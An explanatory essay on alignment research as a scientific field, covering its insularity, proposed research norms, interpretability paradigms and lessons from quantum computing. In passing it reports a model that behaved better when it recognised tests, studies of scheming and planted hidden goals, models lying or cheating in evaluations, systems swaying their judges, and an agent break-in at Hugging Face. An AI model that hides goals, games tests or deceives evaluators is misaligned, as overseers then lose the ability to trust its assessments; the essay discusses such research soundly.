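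Ahmed explained the timing of the study when Hendrix (2024) interviewed her in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field, and Ahmed noticed that some computer science professors accepted money from his fund without asking what ideas it was meant to promote. She had wondered whether the community would still exist a year later, but it kept growing after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt.

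Based on the study, Navaie warns that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members may all come to think alike. Transformer quotes researchers who make a similar complaint about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compare these studies to research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who wanted to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. The critics want better evidence because they take scheming seriously.

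Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community, so they can't show that it is more insular than other young fields. Their own paper also had sympathetic referees, as it appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work, after several of the papers had been hard to publish. The community is also a smaller part of the field than it was, since most recent safety papers at the big conferences have no visible link to its organisations.

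### Eight proposed norms

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research. Researchers would publish their plans in advance, release their data, report failures, and keep a list of what they don't know. The most demanding principle requires at least one independent team to try to disprove each major safety claim. The requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea would mainly have to label guesses as guesses, while a company using a result to justify releasing a model would have to follow the whole code. If publication would be dangerous, a committee could restrict access to the details, but it would have to record publicly that it had done so.

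A small pilot study by Navaie suggests that the field is weakest in independent checking. Of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing any such check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie scored the papers alone.

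A separate audit of eight influential papers is harder to interpret because its text and table disagree. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the scores in the table average 0.75 or 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. This suggests that many authors had made their work easier to verify, even if nobody had yet verified it.

The main obstacle is delay, because a company that lets rivals attack its safety claims will publish more slowly than one that doesn't. Navaie therefore wants conferences and regulators to require the checks, and funders to spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute important results. Paying for refutations seems the easiest place to start, because a single donor could do it without anyone else's agreement. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the code are more reliable.

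### Safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They have their own conferences and often different ideas about what counts as evidence. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure how separate safety and ethics researchers are. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5 per cent used keywords from both subjects. Among researchers with more than one paper, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same group.

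The divide is real, but the 83.1 per cent figure exaggerates it. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both subjects. The calculation apparently leaves out those who used both or assigns each of them to one side, because its result exactly fits the separate figures for safety researchers (73.5 per cent) and ethics researchers (68.2 per cent) when only two groups are assumed.

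Roytburg and Miller found that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. This is better evidence of a divide than the small number of people connecting the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller also emphasise. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide.

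*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,536 AI ethics and AI safety papers on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The model classified 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field.

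A disengaged paper isn't necessarily hostile. Someone who writes about defending image classifiers against attack may have no reason to discuss racial justice, and most papers in any field ignore neighbouring fields. The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked some of them by hand, their answers matched the model's only moderately until they read its explanations and changed some of their own answers.

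The case for joining AI safety and AI ethics is that they share several problems. Researchers in both fields want to understand how models reach decisions and worry about misleading benchmarks. Ethics researchers also ask whose preferences safety researchers should train models to follow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include much of AI ethics. If the fields stay separate, researchers may rediscover each other's methods and give governments competing advice.

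Some of the objections concern priorities. Many ethics researchers think that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that a demand for justice is hard to turn into a change in a model. Merging the two groups wouldn't settle either dispute, and the larger or richer group might impose its view. Two groups with different assumptions are also less likely to overlook the same danger.

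Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working together on shared problems without trying to merge the communities or their philosophies. This seems the better course, since it takes little effort and leaves both sides free to disagree, but it still needs willing researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others and placed less value on research with human subjects. The study recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so technical researchers who never attend such meetings may be even less interested in either.

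## Does alignment research have a paradigm, and does it need one?

Alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as progress, and referees need some idea of that to judge a paper. Many explain the disagreement by calling their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members still dispute the basic concepts. Others reply that at least one branch already has a paradigm, or that looking for a single paradigm would be a mistake.

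### Wentworth's case

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies agency (roughly, what it means for a system to have goals and act on them), argues in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that the field is pre-paradigmatic. He writes that researchers lack both the answers and "the right frames for thinking about the problems". In his view, they are confused about what agency is, and alignment is mostly a problem with technology that nobody has invented yet. He therefore advises newcomers to work out for themselves what the key problems are, and to spend a lot of time explaining their ideas to people who think differently. He compares the field to optics before Newton, which Kuhn considered pre-paradigmatic.

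Wentworth expects these discussions to spread ideas and eventually create a paradigm, but Kuhn's account makes that doubtful. Kuhn thought a paradigm wins acceptance when it solves a few problems that researchers already consider urgent, and solves them better than its rivals do, as Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar did. An alignment researcher with a new framework might therefore do better to find out which problems other groups care about and solve one of them.

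Part of Wentworth's case has weakened since 2021, because researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on, but the conceptual disagreements remain. Jha and colleagues trace the competing meanings of "alignment" to different values and different ideas about which dangers matter. They want researchers to distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" they measure in experiments. How often a model refuses harmful requests, for example, is at best a proxy for alignment.

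### Sharkey's two waves

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, already has a paradigm. He defines a paradigm as a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution, and says that interpretability researchers took almost all of these from computational neuroscience and connectionism.

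Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things, and that one representation can span many neurons. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most strongly activate an artificial neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked in 1959 for what made neurons in the visual system fire. Neuroscientists cool or burn part of a brain to see what stops working, and interpretability researchers switch off part of a model for the same reason. Both groups also value the same kind of discovery. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump neuron" in 2021.

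Sharkey also describes smaller paradigms within this one, which he calls waves. During the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, some machine learning researchers doubted that neural networks had any structure people could understand, so finding any was a contribution in itself. But many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and nobody knew how to interpret them.

The second wave began in 2022, when researchers took up superposition as a possible explanation for their observation that single neurons respond to more than one feature of the input. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three features by giving each one a direction in a plane, with 120 degrees between them. Each neuron then responds to more than one feature. If only the first feature is present, the readings along the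 three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative numbers gives the right answer. If two features are present at once, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works best when features rarely occur together.

They tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Many of the entries had a clear meaning, but nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries missed some features and larger ones split features into several, so the size of the dictionary partly determined what researchers found. The features also gave mixed results on practical tasks. Sharkey thought that by 2025 the second wave had entered what Kuhn called a crisis, in which researchers openly question their basic assumptions.

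He tentatively suggests that a third wave could come from parameter decomposition, a method that his team and others are developing. A sparse autoencoder analyses the activity an input produces, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It looks for components that meet three conditions:

1. They add up to the model's original parameters.
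2. The model needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
3. Each component is as simple as possible.

If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove that component without affecting the model's answers about tax law. A feature can then be defined as whatever property of the input activates a particular component. Researchers can make a dictionary as large as they like, but the components must add up to the original model, which should limit how finely anyone can split them. Sharkey stressed that the method did not yet work well enough on large models to count as a third wave.

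### The replies

Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's explanation of what was new about parameter decomposition, and found that the passage described the existing paradigm just as well. Sharkey answered that the method was bound to resemble the second wave because he had designed it to solve the second wave's problems. Another reader of *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* pointed out that researchers might be able to explain many small components but not a large remaining one, even if the components added up to the whole.

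Others disputed the history. One complained that Sharkey had left out the work of explainable AI researchers outside his community, who had already run into many of the same problems. A reader with a background in neuroscience noted that scientists in almost every field switch something off to see what happens, so the shared method proves little.

The most important reply came from the commenter TsviBT, who asked what else to call a field with no "remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that matter. Interpretability researchers could agree completely on how to study a feature and still be unable to tell whether a model has a hidden goal. Sharkey had partly conceded this, writing that nobody has to be happy with the paradigm and that someone who considers interpretability a branch of machine learning rather than neuroscience could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

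Kuhn later distinguished the paradigms of immature schools from those that guide puzzle-solving, and this distinction largely reconciles the two views. Sharkey shows that interpretability researchers share concepts and methods, but doesn't show that they agree on when they have solved a puzzle.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field has no general rules for getting from an observation to a claim about how a model works. Researchers may be able to read information from a model's activity that the model never uses. When they switch off a component, other parts may compensate and hide what it did. Neuroscientists had similar trouble with zebra finches. If they suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird stops singing, but a bird with permanent damage there recovers its song. Sudden silencing also disrupts other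 circuits, so the silencing experiment alone would exaggerate the region's importance.

### Should the field look for one paradigm?

Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers produce knowledge, thinks they should be wary of settling on a single paradigm. Physicists use a paradigm to explain a phenomenon, whereas alignment researchers are trying to solve a problem. They could concentrate on a basic concept such as agency, hoping that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. But sciences have usually taken decades or centuries to get from their first paradigm to one that answers the questions people later consider fundamental, and powerful AI may arrive much sooner. Alternatively, they could agree on assumptions about what kind of AI people will build and what good behaviour means, and all work on that version of the problem. Shimi thinks it is too early for that, because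 they might make quick progress on the wrong version.

Shimi would let several paradigms coexist, provided that researchers state their assumptions about AI and about good behaviour. Two papers that seem to contradict each other may then turn out to be about different kinds of system. One reader replied that this was itself an attempt to give the field a loose paradigm, and Shimi largely agreed. His objection, then, is to choosing a paradigm too early and too narrowly.

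Some alignment researchers would rather drop Kuhn's vocabulary. They know of no study that defines "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to test his account against the research of the past sixty years. They also doubt that physics is a good model for a field that is trying to build something, especially since AI systems may turn out to be as complicated as living things. Shai asked Sharkey what a typical researcher should do differently if interpretability had no paradigm instead of a poor one. Sharkey wasn't sure the distinction made much practical difference, which suggests that researchers can't use the label to guide their work. Researchers choosing between projects would learn more by asking what result would show each one to be wrong.

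### What would prove each approach wrong?

Researchers get the quickest answers about training methods. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow a set of written principles and can then test whether it does. If the model lies or cheats in the tests, the method has failed. Researchers also deliberately make some models misaligned to find out which methods correct the problem. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists use.

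The results have encouraged many people. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, because the best-known systems were trained by trial and error in simulated worlds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that language models learned much of this understanding from human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA, had put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 40–50 per cent, but lowered his estimate to 5–8 per cent.

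Tests can mislead, though. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives an example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The true rate may be higher still, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Failing a test is good evidence against a training method, but passing is much weaker evidence for it.

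An interpretability researcher can test a claim that predicts the effect of a change. If a feature causes a model to refuse requests, removing it should stop the refusals. Testing whether a whole technique is worth pursuing is harder. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. The scores improved, but the team didn't know what level of accuracy would be good enough. It learned far more from testing its prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar data, because the prediction was mostly false.

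The team calls exercises like this proxy tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. The researchers knew the goal, so they could compare the teams' techniques. But a technique that finds a planted goal may miss one that emerges on its own during training.

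Theorists of agency prove theorems, so other people can check their reasoning. Sometimes a proof rules out a strategy without any experiment. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that nobody can work out a person's values from their behaviour without making assumptions about how rational they are. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. A theorem about how ideal agents behave is much harder to use, because if a real system behaves differently, the theorist can say that it didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. An experiment can refute the theory only if the theorist has said in advance which real systems meet those assumptions.

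### From current systems to more capable ones

Alignment researchers want to know how their methods will work on systems more capable than any they can test. Jan Leike, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, told the publication Transformer that they were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. People can check much of what a model does while its abilities are close to their own. A far more capable system could do work that nobody can check, and would have more ways to hide what it was doing. It might also recognise when it was being tested more reliably than Sonnet 4.5 did.

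In most sciences, researchers can correct a mistake when they find it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that this may not work for alignment, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead someone to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error. Researchers might be unable to tell whether most alignment research is right or wrong. Garriga-Alonso is more hopeful because he thinks AI improves too gradually for any new model to gain a decisive advantage, so people can fail many times and learn from it. The disagreement is mainly about how large the step will be from the last system whose failures people can survive to the first whose failures they can't.

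This is why two careful researchers can see the same result and disagree about whether it is progress. Suppose a training method works on a current model, and both researchers had given it a 50 per cent chance of working on a much more capable one. They agree that a method that will work later has a 95 per cent chance of working now. But the optimist thinks a method that will fail later has only a 30 per cent chance of working now, while the pessimist thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the optimist should now be 76 per cent confident that the method will work on the more capable model, and the pessimist only 51 per cent.

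To settle the matter, they would need to know how often methods that work on weaker models fail on stronger ones. They could get some of this evidence by trying each year's methods, unchanged, on the next year's models, though this would leave out the systems that worry the pessimist most.

### What researchers are giving up, and what they are keeping

Researchers have retreated most clearly from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda called the most ambitious version of interpretability "probably dead". His team at DeepMind now picks problems that matter for safety and uses whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for, and probably wouldn't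 have found them if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

In November 2026 Barez and colleagues counted six research programmes in interpretability. Supporters of one still want a complete account of how models work, because a partial account cannot rule out hidden failures, but they admit that their tools fall far short. Researchers in other programmes study how internal structures form during training, try to predict and prevent bad behaviour before training ends, teach models to explain themselves, or automate the analysis. Barez and colleagues don't consider any one programme best for every purpose.

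Interpretability researchers are therefore using a wider range of methods, but they increasingly agree on how to judge them. Both Nanda's team and the most ambitious researchers now want measurable targets. The ambitious researchers plan to start with lenient measures and adopt stricter ones as their methods improve. For example, they ask whether the parts of a model that supposedly produce a behaviour are enough to reproduce it, and whether the behaviour disappears without them.

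Fewer people who work on training now expect that they will have to get alignment right on the first attempt. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This assessment is partly an informed impression, as the title suggests.

Theorists of agency are far fewer, at least among people who write conference papers, but nobody seems to have shown that their programme is mistaken.

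### Agreement on problems, methods and tests

Researchers can agree on a problem without agreeing on how to approach it or what would count as a solution. Alignment researchers do agree on some problems. Leike, his colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research all told Transformer that the greatest difficulty will come when systems are smarter than people. But they work for only two organisations, and the competing meanings of "alignment" suggest that many researchers would name a different problem.

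Alignment researchers agree less on methods, except within particular groups, but this need not hold the field back. Cryptographers could choose among the rival ciphers in the AES competition because they broadly agreed on what would count as breaking one.

Researchers increasingly agree on tests for narrow tasks on current models, such as finding a planted goal. They have not agreed on a test of whether a method will keep working on much more capable systems, and there may never be a conclusive one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that general guarantees are unavailable even when researchers can specify the goal. It adds that AI systems may change the preferences and values people use to judge them, so a system could pass a test partly because it had influenced the judges.

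Alignment research probably needs better shared tests more than it needs a shared theory. Navaie takes a similar approach, proposing rules for how researchers should support and check their claims. Researchers can follow these rules without first agreeing on what agency is. Navaie builds on essays in which Nora Ammann asks what counts as evidence in alignment research but deliberately proposes no rules.

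A shared test can also become standard too early. Regulators adopted the Ames test before anyone knew how many carcinogens it missed. If alignment researchers make finding planted goals a standard test, someone should check whether techniques that do well on it also find goals that nobody planted.

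## Can alignment research become established faster than earlier fields did?

Alignment researchers may not have long to agree on better tests. The eight successful technology fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied took a median of 18 years to become self-sustaining, and some people building AI expect human-level systems much sooner. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent. If they are right, a student who starts a doctorate now may finish it after such a system exists.

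Quantum computing is the most encouraging precedent. Snodin and Kinniment judged that the field could still have faded in 1993 but was self-sustaining by 1996.

### How quantum computing took off

Theorists had been thinking about quantum computers since at least 1981, when the physicist Richard Feynman gave a keynote lecture on the subject, but nobody had found a practical use for them. Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, recalls hearing a talk in 1992 about a problem that quantum computers seemed to solve faster than ordinary ones. He thought the problem was contrived and started looking for a real one. He made no progress until he read a paper by Dan Simon that had been submitted to a leading computer science conference. Shor was on the programme committee and argued for the paper, but the committee rejected it.

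Simon had shown that a quantum computer could quickly find the period of a certain kind of function, meaning how far apart its values repeat. Finding a period can also help factor a number. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 6. Raising 2 to half the period gives 8, and the numbers on either side of it, 7 and 9, share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. For a number with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer has no known efficient way to find the period, but Shor worked out how a quantum computer could do it.

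Shor first solved a related problem, in April 1994, and presented the solution at a seminar on a Tuesday. That weekend Umesh Vazirani, who had given the 1992 talk, called to say he had heard that Shor could factor. The rumour had changed as it spread, but Shor had solved factoring since the seminar.

The result mattered to people with no interest in quantum physics, because RSA and other widely used ciphers are secure only if factoring is hard. By August the US standards agency, NIST, had held a workshop for physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and people from the intelligence agencies. *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm* quotes researchers who had written that an efficient factoring algorithm would be a good way of "pumping funding" into quantum computers. They say Shor found one within hours of their sending the final version to the editors.

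Experimenters could start quickly because some of them already had the equipment. Chris Monroe, a physicist at NIST's laboratory in Boulder, said the field "sort of fell in our laps". Physicists there were already using lasers to control trapped ions, which they hoped would make better atomic clocks. At a conference in Boulder that summer, Artur Ekert explained the new ideas to atomic physicists. His talk inspired Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller to design a quantum computer made from a line of trapped ions. In December 1995, Monroe and David Wineland at NIST announced the first logic gate based on individual quantum bits, or qubits.

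Quantum computing also survived a serious objection. Rolf Landauer pointed out in May 1994 that quantum computers seemed to have no way of correcting errors. Factoring a number large enough to matter might take a billion steps, so each step would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion, which experimenters considered impossible. An ordinary computer can correct errors by keeping three copies of each bit and taking a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. A quantum computer can't use this method because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

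Shor found a way round this in 1995. One code protected qubits against one kind of error but made a second kind three times as likely, and another code did the reverse. By combining them, he could spread one qubit's state over nine qubits and correct any error in a single one of the nine. According to *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), within two and a half years of the factoring algorithm theorists had an "accuracy threshold theorem", which showed that long calculations are possible if the hardware's error rate is low enough.

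Quantum computing took about fifteen years to become established, counting from Feynman's lecture, which is not much less than the median. The years from 1993 to 1996 were only the last part of that period. Shor's algorithm had such a rapid effect because there were already theorists who understood it, laboratories that could act on it and a rich government agency that needed to know whether its codes were safe.

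### What would a comparable result be?

Jeff Lagarias, a colleague of Shor's, checked Shor's first quantum algorithm and found one small error, which was easy to fix. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Alignment researchers can't check their most important claims as easily, because those claims are about systems that don't exist yet.

One candidate is a theorem of the kind that Resolution, the new alignment organisation that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, hopes to prove. Resolution wants to show that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour will fall to a tolerable level given enough training time and data, which it calls an asymptotic guarantee. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution plans to rely on assumptions about training that real systems may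 not strictly meet. Just as Shor's algorithm assumed an ideal machine and needed error correction to work on real ones, alignment would then need a second result showing that the guarantee still holds when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

A series of successful predictions might be more persuasive. Suppose a research group predicted, before each new model was trained, which kinds of misbehaviour it would show, and was right several times in a row about things that surprised everyone else. Companies and governments could check the record without understanding the theory behind it, though it would still be weak evidence about a model much more capable than its predecessors.

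An alarming demonstration could attract people too, since part of the interest in Shor's algorithm came from its threat to encryption. Something like this has already happened at OpenAI, whose tally of work on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026. The company gives the aftermath of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as one reason. But a break-in mostly shows the need for new methods, whereas Shor's algorithm gave other researchers one to build on.

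Quantum computing had little funding before 1994, whereas AI safety donors already expect to give more than $1 billion this year. A breakthrough in alignment would therefore probably improve the field's standards more than its funding, because it would give researchers an example of a solved problem.

### Faster research and slower checking

Researchers in earlier fields had to do nearly all the work themselves. AI agents now do a growing share of it. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared in November, the company estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

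| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | not given | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI warned that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, not just greater ability. The agents are still valuable to researchers. The median respondent in OpenAI's survey would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep them. But people still have to supervise the agents. If a project has five tasks of two to four hours each, and success on each is independent, the agents will complete all five unaided only about 2 per cent of the time.

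Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) conclude that the bottleneck in scientific work is moving to experiments and checking. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, they surveyed more than 600 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. But many also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and they spent a lot of time verifying what AI had produced.

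Suppose a project takes ten months, with five spent on reading, coding and analysis and five on testing and checking. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half months. Even if the first half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

Alignment researchers have one advantage over biologists, because most of their experiments run on computers and agents can do many of them. Checking the results is harder. An agent can quickly produce a study that seems to show a model is safe, and an expert may need weeks to find the flaw in it. Referees' attention was already scarce, which is why the Alignment Journal plans to pay them.

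AI may also narrow what researchers work on. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that those exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. Codreanu and colleagues report a shift towards less risky questions. If most alignment researchers take suggestions from the same few models, the field could settle on one approach without anyone choosing it.

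### Sequent and Resolution

The non-profit Resolution launched on 10 June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They include Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. The founders want to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

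*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Coefficient will be the organisation's only funder at first. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The full grant, which goes to one organisation, is eight times what the Sloan Foundation spent on cognitive science, before adjusting for inflation.

Resolution's founders think that automation works best when theory and experiment are used to check each other. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good, and a theoretical test passes 90 per cent of the good ideas and 10 per cent of the bad ones. About 45 good ideas and 95 bad ones remain. An equally accurate experimental test whose errors are independent of the first test's would leave about 40 good ideas and 10 bad ones. But if both tests make mistakes on the same ideas, the second will remove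 almost none of the remaining bad ones.

That weakness is serious, because the same models may write the theory, run the experiments and judge the results. Resolution suggests having models from different families check each other's work. This should help if the models were trained differently enough to make different mistakes.

The founders know the objections well. One of them, Jacob Pfau, posted *Automated alignment is harder than you think* less than a month before the launch. The founders say they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems involved aren't scheming. They think the main difficulty is judgement, such as knowing which theorems are worth proving and choosing good definitions. Since June, OpenAI has published new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and computer science. These results make it more plausible that AI can prove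 theorems about alignment, but someone still has to decide whether the theorems describe real systems.

### Models that outsiders can't study

Delbrück's group could mail its viruses to anyone who wanted them. The most capable AI models belong to a few companies, and Resolution expects some of these models to stay out of general use long after they are developed. A company may refuse to share such a model with outsiders who lack strong security, or may need someone else's permission to share it. Resolution is large partly so that several research teams can share the cost of security.

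The kind of access researchers have also matters. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models. They can test how the models behave, but they can't examine the internal computations or change the training. Outsiders can examine the internals of weaker open models, but they then have to argue that the strongest models work the same way.

Computing costs widen the gap. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The average Alignment Project grant of £450,000, or about $600,000, would pay for roughly a year of working days at the median rate, or just over five weeks at the 90th-percentile rate, with nothing left for salaries.

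Cryptographers outside government faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when intelligence agencies kept most of the expertise secret. These cryptographers rebuilt much of the subject on their own, but they needed little more than mathematics and ordinary computers. Alignment theorists may be able to do the same. Being cut off can even help a theorist. Alexei Kitaev, in Russia, heard about Shor's factoring result but couldn't get the paper, so he worked out a different proof, which gave quantum computing a new algorithm. But nobody can work out the internal structure of an unreleased model this way.

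Joining a company would solve the access problem, but Resolution's founders chose not to. They think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles. Clark welcomed this independence in *Import AI 461*, although he co-founded Anthropic.

### Slow or fast institutions?

Universities usually need years to approve a degree, hire professors and train the first students, while fellowships and non-profits can start within months. If powerful AI arrives in two or three years, most of the work that affects it will have to come from people who are already trained or can learn quickly. These people would also benefit from sharing their work quickly. Resolution's founders point out that groups that share their work only every six months would get very few rounds of discussion before powerful AI arrives.

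But fast institutions hire experienced researchers without training new ones to replace them. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits that recruiting senior researchers may worsen a shortage and harm the prospects of junior ones. It has asked for ideas about postdoctoral posts for younger researchers with their own research agendas. University departments are good at training researchers because they have to teach students every year, even when other work is urgent.

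Forecasts may also be wrong. Quantum computing became self-sustaining in 1996, but Time called progress since Shor's discovery "glacial" and recalled the joke that useful machines were always 10 to 20 years away. Steady funding from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Department kept the work going, and an NSA official quoted by MeriTalk said the agency had paid for "hundreds if not thousands" of PhD students in quantum and related fields. Workshops and an exciting result established the field quickly, and slow institutions then supplied the people it needed for the next three decades.

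Suppose a donor can pay for either fellowships that produce ten useful projects a year for three years, or a department that produces nothing for five years and then five projects a year for twenty. The fellowships produce 30 projects whether powerful AI makes further work pointless after three years or after 25. The department produces none in the first case and 100 in the second. On these invented figures, the department is the better choice if the longer timeline has more than a 30 per cent chance.

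That may make the department look too good. Legg's provisional estimate of 65 per cent leaves a 35 per cent chance that minimal AGI won't arrive before 2028, but it could easily arrive in 2029, before the department had produced anything. A donor needs to know how likely a long delay is, which can't be inferred from a forecast for 2028. In the spring of 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reported that a growing number of AI researchers considered language models a dead end. The mathematical results since then are evidence against that view, but they don't show when human-level systems will arrive.

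The timeline also depends on what companies and governments do. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A five-year slowdown would give a new department enough time to train its first doctoral students.
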